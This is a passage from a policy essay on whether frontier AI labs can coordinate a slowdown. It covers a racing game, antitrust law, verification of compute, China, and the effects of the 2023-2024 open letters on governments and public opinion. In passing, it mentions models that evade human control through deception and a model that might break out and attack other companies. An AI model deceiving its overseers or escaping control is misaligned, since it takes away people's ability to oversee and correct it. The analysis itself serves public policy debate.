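Karpf was particularly sceptical of the embedded evaluators. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks, but they have power because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. Without that government backing, Karpf expected something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who has the same skills and works in the same office for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may go easy on the company in the meantime. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors.

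Part of this criticism is out of date. Karpf wrote in September that Amodei trusted the industry to regulate itself, but the September plan already asked governments to impose evaluators on other companies, and in November Amodei asked Congress for a law that would also cover Anthropic. METR's report was also more candid than Karpf's comparison with Enron suggests, since the evaluators told readers how much Anthropic had removed. But his point about enforcement still stands, because the evaluators could do nothing about the removals except disclose them. Until a law requires the evaluators' presence, Anthropic decides how long they stay and what they may publish, and it can change or drop its 14-day wait without asking anyone.

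## Whether the companies could slow down without the government

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, Anthropic put off its next training run in November, and neither waited for a law. Both decisions raise doubts about the pacing statement's reason for turning to the government, which was that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. None of the earlier letters made that claim explicitly. The pause letter called on all labs to pause together, which assumes competitive pressure without explaining it. The extinction statement asks for no action, and a company can drop a non-disparagement agreement, as another letter asked, without falling behind competitors.

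### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the case for going to the government runs like this:

1. AI research may soon speed up so much that people cannot understand or control the results.
2. Extra time would let people reduce that danger.
3. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and the rivals keep most of the danger alive.
4. So no company will slow down alone for long enough to matter.
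5. The companies cannot arrange a joint slowdown among themselves.
6. So the government has to help.

*Pacing the Frontier* asserts that there is danger, that more time is needed and that the companies are under competitive pressure. It gives only one reason why the companies cannot arrange a slowdown themselves, which is that the tools do not exist. It does not mention antitrust law, which became the main subject of dispute in the autumn.

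Readers tend to turn the claim about pressure into a stronger claim that no company will slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his own comment beside the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and The Next Web took the statement itself as an admission that no company or country will slow down alone. Two companies did resist the pressure and accept the disadvantage, so the stronger claim is false for slowdowns of a few weeks. Nobody has tested it on a slowdown of a year. The disadvantage probably rises steeply with length, because a lab with a three-month lead can give up six weeks and still be ahead, but not a year.

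### A two-company game

Whether it makes sense for a company to slow down alone depends on how dangerous the race is, and an invented game can show exactly how. Two equal companies each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, to slow down or to race. If both slow down, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, since they spend heavily and neither pulls ahead. If only one races, it gets 3.5 and the other gets 0. Each company that races also lowers each company's payoff by d, the expected harm from its racing, so each loses 2d when both race.

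The table gives one company's result at three levels of danger.

| d | Both slow | It races alone | It slows alone | Both race | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 3.3 | −0.2 | 0.6 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8 | −0.7 | −0.4 | Do what the other does |
| 1.2 | 3 | 2.3 | −1.2 | −1.4 | Slow down, whatever the other does |

If the other company slows down, the payoff is 3.5 − d for racing and 3 for slowing down, so racing is the better choice as long as d is below 0.5. If the other company races, the payoff is 1 − 2d for racing and −d for slowing down, so racing is the better choice as long as d is below 1.

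At d = 0.2 both companies race and get 0.6 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a company would still do better by racing even if it were certain its rival had slowed down. For the same reason, verification is not enough without a penalty. If inspectors caught 40% of cheats and fined each one 1, the expected fine of 0.4 would exceed the 0.3 gained by cheating.

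At d = 0.7, each company would rather slow down if the other does too. Slowing is the better choice when the chance that the other company slows is above 2(1 − d), which is 60% here. The threshold is 80% at d = 0.6 and 20% at d = 0.9. Verification decides the outcome in this range because it can raise a company's confidence above the threshold.

At d = 1.2, slowing down is a company's best choice even if the other company races. A company that slows down alone still does badly (−1.2), but it would do worse if it raced too (−1.4), because it would add its own share of the danger.

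Real companies choose repeatedly. Suppose they play the d = 0.2 game every few months, and each threatens to race permanently if the other ever cheats. A company that cheats then gains 0.3 once and loses 2.4 in every later round. Cooperation can hold as long as the companies value each round at least a ninth as much as the one before, which is an easy condition to meet. Ordinary cartels survive this way without a court to enforce their agreements.

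Automated research may break that mechanism, which works only if a company notices the cheating while it can still respond. Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes on AI policy, expects that full automation would bring a jump like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours, where it used to take three to six months. If he is roughly right, about 30 such jumps could happen between monthly inspections, and a company that cheated might be too far ahead to catch.

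There are also more than two companies. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted at least five frontier labs in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). If a lab is 90% sure that each of four rivals will comply, and thinks they decide independently, it can be only about 66% sure that all four will.

### "They could just stop"

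The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky responded to the pacing statement, "It is their company. They could just stop." He is right that nobody forces them to continue. His harsher criticism is the implication that the signers are acting in bad faith, since they talk as if d were above 1 but keep working as if it were below 1.

Sincere people can do that, because d measures only the harm that one company adds. Drake Thomas, for example, estimates a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. If one lab could lower that to 38% by leaving the race, an employee there could find 40% horrifying and still think that stopping alone would achieve little. This answers Sinofsky, but it is suspiciously convenient for people at the labs. If every lab reasons this way, the risk stays at 40%.

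Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, rejected the premise behind that answer. In remarks that Zvi reproduced in August, he said he did not think it was rational for anyone to be doing capabilities research at a frontier lab at that point. He denied that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma, because one lab's stopping makes it easier for others to stop. In the game, his argument holds for some values of d. If one company publicly slows down first and d is 0.7, its rival gets 3 for slowing down and 2.8 for racing, so it slows down too. Leading by example can therefore work at levels of danger well below the level that would justify a company's stopping whatever its rival does. At d = 0.2, however, the rival gets 3.3 for racing, so it races.

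Irving accepted that his conclusion depends on how dangerous the situation is. Zvi did not think it was dangerous enough yet, but he was much less confident of this than he had been two weeks earlier, before the details of the Hugging Face break-in came out. In November, Amodei wrote that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". His estimate of d is therefore below 1, but only Anthropic would decide when its view had changed.

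The companies may disagree about the danger. If one puts d at 1.2 and the other at 0.2, the first slows down while the second races ahead, so the less worried company ends up leading at the frontier. Many safety-minded people give this as their reason for staying at a leading lab, and it is also a reason for a rule that binds everyone.

When OpenAI endorsed the statement, it described pacing as a future need, for a time when AI development may be accelerating too fast. In the game, this corresponds to a rising d. As d increases from 0.2 to 1.2, the companies move from a stage where only penalties would help, to one where verification is enough, and then to one where each would stop voluntarily. Waiting for the last stage would be reckless, since every company would have to recognise it in time. Zvi similarly argued for preparing early, because without groundwork the world will either fail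 to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means.

### What the labs could design themselves

John Schulman would like labs to start designing coordination mechanisms themselves, which makes sense if d is between 0.5 and 1. Companies that would all rather slow down together have a reason to pay for the checks that let them trust one another.

The companies could build on a scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They all resume once adequate precautions are in place. The paper describes several versions, from a purely voluntary one that relies on public pressure to one in which the law requires the pause. In an intermediate version, a single auditor tests every company's models, so no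 company has to rely on a rival's report of its own results.

This scheme specifies what would trigger a slowdown, which the pacing statement leaves open. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the scheme is coordinated because a lab would also pause over a competitor's model, and that is harder to agree to than pausing over its own.

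Andrew Ng took the opposite view from Schulman's when the pause letter came out. He called the moratorium "a terrible idea", partly because only governments could enforce one, according to Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023). He was right about enforcement when d is low, because somebody has to impose the penalty. When d is higher, the companies could slow down somewhat on their own.

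In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly's website, legislators called on all frontier labs to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the labs would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify (New York State Assembly, 2026). They turned to the labs because they thought AI would probably advance faster than governments could act, but they did not present the framework as a substitute for government action. However, competitors who negotiate how fast they will improve their products may be breaking federal law, and a letter from state legislators would not protect them.

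### Why would China wait?

The economist Christian Catalini asked of the pacing statement, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The question dates back to the earlier letters. In 2023 the technology investor Daniel Petre imagined the big American companies stopping by magic and asked, "do you really think the Chinese are going to stop?" The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank friendly to the technology industry, argued that the United States should speed up because China might race ahead.

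Catalini's objection does not apply to the statement's text, because the signers asked for an international effort so that American labs would not slow down alone. It is a much better objection to the plans that followed, which begin with American companies and leave China for later. Hammond, who favours such a plan, called China "a bridge we won't cross" until the companies have solved the problem at home.

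How a domestic slowdown would affect the American lead depends on how fast labs in each country progress. Suppose again that today's rate is 1, that automated research would raise it to 10, and that pacing would hold American labs at 3. Suppose also that American labs lead Chinese labs by six months of progress at today's rate. If the Chinese labs stay at 1, the American lead keeps growing even under pacing. If they automate their research and reach 10, they gain seven months' worth of progress at today's rate every month and close the gap in 26 days.

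So American labs could pace themselves for a while without losing any of their lead, but only until Chinese labs automate. A pause, which is a rate of 0, would shrink the lead immediately, by one month for every month it lasted. The six months that the pause letter asked for would have used up the whole lead.

Amodei claimed in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing the American lead. By this arithmetic he could be right about the near future, but only if China stays behind in automation or joins the agreement. He wants chip export controls to continue alongside any talks. The controls would help keep China behind, but they may well make it harder to bring China into the agreement.

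China also has reason not to race, because an uncontrollable AI would harm Chinese companies and officials as much as anyone. If they thought d was about 0.7, they would slow down once they were fairly sure that the Americans had. They have as much reason to question whether America would wait as Americans have to question whether China would.

### What competitors may not agree on

If d is 0 in the two-company game, the race is perfectly safe, but the companies would still rather slow down together, because they get 3 each instead of 1. They save the money they would have spent racing, while their customers, whom the game leaves out, wait longer for better products. American antitrust law exists to stop companies from agreeing to slow down for profit, and from outside, such an agreement can look identical to one made for safety.

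The main rule, in the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn "naked restraints", such as competitors fixing prices, limiting output or dividing up customers. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damage suffered.

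Under antitrust law, whether the companies may slow down depends on whether they agree with each other to do it. A lab may slow down on its own, publish its reasons, and hope that others follow. Competitors may also petition the government together, so the pacing statement itself carries little legal risk. They can usually share information about security flaws, and they can write safety standards through an open standards body. The legal risk begins when two labs agree on a release date, a cap on training or a rate of improvement, or privately exchange plans that would let each predict what the other will do, and pacing would largely consist of such steps.

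On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed an antitrust lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies made an illegal deal largely on September 12, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all responded favourably in public. They say slower progress makes a subscription worth less, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

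Four public statements of broad agreement seem like weak evidence of a deal. None of the leaders had committed to a date or a rate, and the plaintiffs would also have to show that the slowdown reduced the value of what they paid for. But the suit shows that even statements like these can lead to a lawsuit. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption.

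Specialists disagree about whether current law gives AI companies enough room to coordinate a slowdown. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, collected anonymous answers from antitrust experts on whether the companies need special protection to coordinate a slower rollout. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not report how many people answered, so "most" could mean only a few people.

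One expert thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that a court may weigh safety at all. In the 1978 National Society of Professional Engineers case, the Supreme Court refused to accept the engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because cheap engineering endangers the public. On this reading, a lab could prove that its agreement made a catastrophe less likely and still lose, because the court would count only benefits to competition.

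Several experts suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. A prompt letter would help a good deal with talks about testing methods or incident reports. But it would not bind private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the September lawsuit.

### The exemption the companies did not get

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. The two were partly talking about different things. Companies can build better safeguards and describe them publicly without a waiver, but Amodei's plan also included common limits on the rate of progress.

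The request seems to have grown. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. That is a much bigger request than permission to talk about safety, and a report that "the labs want an antitrust waiver" could mean either one.

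Hammond had already proposed a legal route in the summer, through Section 708 of the Defense Production Act. The section lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors when conditions may threaten the national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The federal government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

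Under Hammond's version, the labs would form a consortium with narrow protection for sharing safety and security practices. The consortium would enforce a protocol for coordinated delays and fund an independent body to test models, collect incident reports and monitor how companies use AI internally. This is the most complete proposal for putting the statement's request into practice. It does not require a new act of Congress, but it does require a willing administration, because the president must find a threat to national defence and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose.

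The administration's first responses were cold. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI czar until March, answered Anthropic and OpenAI the day after Amodei's essay. He told them to go ahead and slow down, but to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told them to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. Two days later, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

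Some people outside the administration shared this suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse, but supported holding safety talks under a different structure.

Sacks gave the same answer as Sinofsky and added a legal theory, but his answer has a major gap. According to Constantin, he told the two companies that they could most easily avoid superintelligence by agreeing not to create it. If he meant that each company should decide separately, he was ignoring the competitive pressure that the signers had described. If he meant that they should agree with each other, he was recommending the same conduct that the subscribers sued over five days later.

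His point about liability is better. Product liability makes a company pay for the harm its product does to others, which raises the cost of racing. At d = 0.2, an expected bill of more than 0.3 for each company that races would make slowing down worthwhile if the other company slowed too, and a bill of more than 0.8 would make it worthwhile whatever the other company did. From December 9, the European Union will extend strict product liability to standalone software, so an injured person will not have to prove fault.

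Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for and that are easy to trace to one product. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so once damages exceed that amount, a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. After the kind of catastrophe many signers fear, no one would collect damages at all. Sacks's remedy therefore works far better for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice than for research that runs out of control.

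### Checking a slowdown

Even without an exemption, the companies can build ways to verify a slowdown, which is most of what the pacing statement asks for. Some checks already exist. A data centre large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide, because it is visible in satellite images and draws as much power as a city. Embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. Labs can also measure how much AI speeds up their own research, although METR's report on Anthropic showed how much of the evidence a company may want to keep from its rivals.

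Research on stronger methods has concentrated on the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches that states could eventually combine, so that the whole system would not fail if one approach did. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. The aim is to confirm what a large group of chips is doing without exposing the model or the data. Many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined cheat.

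Most of this work fits a limit on large training runs better than a limit on automated research. A training run uses thousands of chips for weeks in a recognisable pattern. AI agents that do research mostly read, write code and run small experiments, often on the same kind of chips that serve paying customers. An inspector who confirmed that a cluster was running Claude, not training its successor, would still not know whether Claude was answering customers or designing the next training method. The inspector would also need to see what the agents were working on, which is among the information companies guard most closely.

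Even perfect inspection would not settle what happens to a company that fails it. Karpf's point that bank supervisors need government fines behind them applies here too, and the result of the game at d = 0.2 supports the same conclusion. The labs could write penalties into a contract with one another, but a contract that fines a company for improving its product too quickly would be very strong evidence for an antitrust plaintiff.

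## What followed the letters of 2023 and 2024

Companies and governments have had more than two years to respond to the three earlier letters, long enough to look for effects. The usual mistake is to credit a letter with whatever happened next. For example, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on March 31, 2023, two days after the pause letter made the news, and the dates alone could suggest that the letter prompted the block. The authority objected to how OpenAI collected personal data and to the lack of any age check, and it let the service return a month later, once OpenAI had made changes.

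### How to tell whether a letter made a difference

Better evidence of a letter's influence comes from officials who cite it and from rules that contain what its signers asked for. The date work on a rule began also matters, because a letter cannot have caused work that was already under way, though it may have sped it up.

That last check matters because an unexpected change is much better evidence of a letter's influence than one that was probably coming. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government had a 60% chance of adopting a rule without a letter, and the letter raised the chance to 66%. If the rule passes, the chance that the letter made the difference is 6/66, or about 9%. If the letter had instead raised the chance from 2% to 10% and the rule passed, the chance that it made the difference would be 8/10, or 80%.

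Citations can overstate or understate a letter's influence. A minister may quote a letter to promote a plan that officials finished months earlier, and a company may become more careful without telling anyone why. Peter Reiner, who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that nobody could know whether the labs would otherwise have rushed even faster. He believed they had slowed down but gave no evidence.

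### The pause letter

No lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. The clearest case is Google, which announced on May 10, 2023, seven weeks after the date on the pause letter, that it was training Gemini. It presented the model in December as a rival to GPT-4. The British government published its plan for light regulation of AI on March 29, the day the letter made the news.

Politicians noticed the letter. Zvi pointed to a Fox News headline, published within days of the letter, about Democrats and Republicans uniting around calls to regulate AI. On March 30, UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, cited the call for a pause when it urged governments to adopt its existing recommendation on AI ethics.

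The most substantial reply came on April 17 from a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act. They found some of the letter too alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention. They asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to call a world summit on it. Senator Cory Booker told a hearing on May 16 that nobody was pausing and that no institution existed to enforce a pause.

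These officials treated the letter as a reason to regulate AI or hold a summit, but none took up its main demand. That would have suited many of the early signers Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, who had wanted attention more than a pause.

The pause letter's secondary demands had more success than its call for a pause. Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed three of them: oversight of highly capable systems, tracking of large computing clusters, and watermarks on AI-generated material. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests, and it required owners of very large clusters to report them. The threshold was roughly five times the computation used to train GPT-4, which the research group Epoch AI estimates at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The order thus gave regulators a numerical threshold, which the pause letter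 lacked, but a company that crossed it only had to file a report.

The letter probably helped these measures win support, but it is hard to find one that depended on it. Watermarking and audits were already standard proposals, and the drafters had taken the idea of limiting computation from OpenAI, which they quoted. European governments had already agreed in December 2022 that the AI Act should cover general-purpose models.

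### The extinction statement in London and Washington

The extinction statement has a better claim to influence, particularly in Britain. The order of events in 2023 matters here.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 13 | The British government announces a taskforce on foundation models, the large models behind chatbots |
| April 24 | It gives the taskforce an initial £100 million |
| May 4 | The White House calls in the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft |
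| May 24 | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets Altman, Hassabis and Amodei; their joint statement mentions "existential threats" |
| May 30 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| June 7 | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |
| July 21 | Seven companies accept voluntary commitments at the White House |
| October 26 | Sunak quotes the extinction statement in a speech |
| October 30 | Biden signs the executive order |
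| November 1–2 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park for the summit |

Sunak responded to the statement almost immediately, assuring people that the government was looking at it very carefully. He announced the summit eight days after the statement came out. Von der Leyen quoted the statement to the European Parliament in September, and Sunak read it aloud a week before the summit opened to explain why governments should act. *Big bang, low bar* records that the question of existential risk reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the summit.

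But Sunak had discussed existential threats with the same three company heads six days before they signed, and the money for the taskforce came a month before that meeting. The statement therefore did not introduce him to the subject, but it probably gave him a respectable way to talk about it in public and helped shift the summit's focus towards the most extreme risks. At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction.

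The American evidence is weaker. The White House had begun pressing the companies on May 4, when it also announced that several of them would open their models to public testing. The July commitments continued that work. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their models before release, protect them from theft and develop watermarks. These promises mostly covered future models more powerful than those already on the market.

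The executive order came closer to the signers' worry. It defined the models it covered partly by dangers including the ability to evade human control through deception. But it also dealt at length with bias, fraud and jobs, and Biden had other sources of alarm. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. No one can say how much the film, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and months of staff work each contributed to the order.

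President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, so any contribution the statement made to it did not last. The British taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which still tests frontier models. The government had announced the taskforce before either letter of 2023 appeared.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

The right-to-warn letter's main achievement seems to be that OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. In their first principle, the signers called on companies to drop such agreements, and OpenAI did so at about the same time.

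OpenAI had already changed course when the letter appeared on June 4, 2024. Vox reported on the company's non-disparagement agreements on May 17, and on May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them, except where the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) attributes the company's retreat to media coverage.

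Daniel Kokotajlo and other former employees, rather than the letter, can fairly be credited with getting OpenAI to change its contracts. It is easy to credit the letter by mistake because some of the same people were involved. Kokotajlo had refused to sign a lifelong agreement, putting nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk. His refusal helped expose the terms, and he then helped organise the letter.

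Anthropic's case fits the letter's timing better. In July 2024 the company acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and it told the people who had signed them that they were free to raise safety concerns. That October it added a commitment to its safety policy not to use such clauses to discourage anyone from raising safety concerns publicly. Both steps came after the letter and match part of its first principle. But people had also been questioning Anthropic's contracts directly, and the scandal at OpenAI would have given any lab a reason to review its own agreements.

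### The four principles in late 2026

Two pieces of legislation address many of the same issues as the letter. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill.

| Principle | Company practice | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism over risk | OpenAI released former staff before the letter; Anthropic adopted a written policy after it | Overrides contracts that block protected reports, not those that forbid criticism in general | Protects reports to officials and managers, not criticism in general |
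| Anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body | OpenAI has an internal hotline | Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel | Protects reports, but requires no such channel |
| Open criticism, with trade secrets protected | Hard to verify from outside | No protection for going to the public | No protection for going to the public |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | No commitment known | None | None |

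SB 53 still protects less criticism than the signers wanted. It stops developers from using contracts to block certain reports to the authorities, but it does not stop them from paying a departing researcher to keep quiet about a risk outside the law's definitions. OpenAI's release of former employees from non-disparagement terms in May 2024 had not settled the matter. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements had discouraged staff from approaching regulators.

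The letter's signers have made the most progress on the anonymous channel. SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company, update them on what happens next, and pass the reports to directors and officers. That covers the board, but the law doesn't require the channel to reach regulators or an independent body.

The law also protects fewer people than the signers had in mind. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a danger may not qualify. According to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

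As Sayidali and colleagues explain, SB 53 protects safety disclosures only where the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The federal bill uses a lower standard, a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. American law has long protected government employees who report such dangers, but seldom private-sector workers.

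The Hugging Face break-in shows how much the wording matters. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw it and warned a government body, and they think it unclear whether current law would have protected that person. SB 53 might not have, because an employee who predicted exactly what happened, a theft of test answers and a few compromised accounts, would have been describing harm far below $1 billion. To qualify, they would have needed reasonable grounds to fear something much worse. The federal bill would be more likely to protect someone who gave a specific warning that a model might break out and attack other companies.

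Open criticism depends on a company's culture, which outsiders can hardly inspect. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that other staff will draw their own conclusions. The case does not prove that OpenAI punishes critics, but it does show that there is little reason to trust a company's promise to welcome criticism unless someone outside can investigate.

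Neither the state law nor the federal bill adopts the signers' most radical principle, which concerned **publishing confidential information**. Both are written for warnings made to a manager or an official. An employee who has tried those routes and then goes to a newspaper has about as little protection as in June 2024.

### A bill without a vote

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025. The bill has three sponsors from each party, including him. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office gave a reason that could have come from the letter, complaining that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements were deterring staff from talking to the federal government. Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double the lost pay, and companies could not force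 the dispute into private arbitration. The bill probably comes closer than any other proposed federal law to matching a demand in any of the three letters.

The bill has not advanced despite its support. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee that has the bill. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, lists no action after the day of introduction. That month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

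Congress has also made little progress on AI legislation more broadly. As of August 3, 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, included only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. Two and a half years after the right-to-warn letter, its signers have part of what they asked for in one state, and a well-supported bill is pending in Congress.

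### What the public thought

Letters can also work through public opinion. The research organisation Rethink Priorities ran two large surveys of Americans in spring 2023, one about a pause and one about the extinction statement, and their results are easy to confuse.

| | April 2023 | June 2–3, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A pause on some AI research | The extinction statement |
| US adults in the analysis | 2,444 | 2,407 |
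| Support | 51% | 58% |
| Oppose | 25% | 22% |
| Neutral | 20% | 18% |

In the June survey, Rethink Priorities also asked whether people agreed with the statement; 59% did and 26% disagreed. These figures don't measure support for the pause letter, and it is easier to agree that a risk deserves priority than to support a halt to research. Rethink Priorities warned that agreement with the statement might not carry over to specific policies.

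Both surveys recruited people through Prolific, a website whose members are paid to take part in studies. The researchers then adjusted the answers to match the adult population by age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. For example, people over 45 might be half the population but a quarter of a sample. If 65% of them and 45% of younger people agreed with a statement, the raw result would be 50% and the adjusted result 55%. Such an adjustment cannot correct for differences between people over 45 who join a survey website and those who don't.

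Support for a pause varied somewhat with the wording of the question. The polling company YouGov had found 58–61% support across its versions. One of them said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, while Rethink Priorities wrote that "some" had signed and added that others disagreed. Rethink Priorities thought this more neutral framing might explain its lower figure. That explanation is incomplete, because YouGov still found 60% support when it included an opposing argument. Support outweighed opposition in every version and in every group that Rethink Priorities examined.

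This support was shallow. In April, 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. In June, people gave an average probability of 26% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up. The median was 15%, and the most common answer was around 1%.

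The June survey cannot show whether the extinction statement changed anyone's mind, because no earlier survey had asked about it. The closest before-and-after comparison is a question about worry, which Rethink Priorities asked in both April and June. A randomly chosen person in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen person in April, where 50% would mean no difference. The June survey began only three days after the statement came out, so it may have been too early to tell.

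Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and do not see the warnings as being about them. Concern rose more when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health.

Support for regulation is nevertheless high. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. By December, another poll had found that voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Both polls followed three years in which AI became much more capable, so they are poor evidence of the letters' effect.

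### The complaint that extinction talk is a distraction

Many critics of the 2023 letters thought they would do harm. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* reports that the editors called such fearmongering unconstructive. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru saw the talk of extinction as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased systems and the loss of privacy.

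The complaint has some force because attention is limited. A minister who spends a day on rogue superintelligence does not spend it on the software that wrongly refuses someone a loan. Discussing a disaster that its future products might cause also suits a company, since nobody can sue over that yet. The people who set the agenda are seldom the people harmed by present systems. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy groups in the global North use the language of existential risk to attract investment while ignoring people who already suffer elsewhere. The same article reports a milder version of the complaint from the British House of Lords, which thought fears of apocalypse were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation.

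Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the complaint into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
3. It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
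4. It leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet.

The second premise is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

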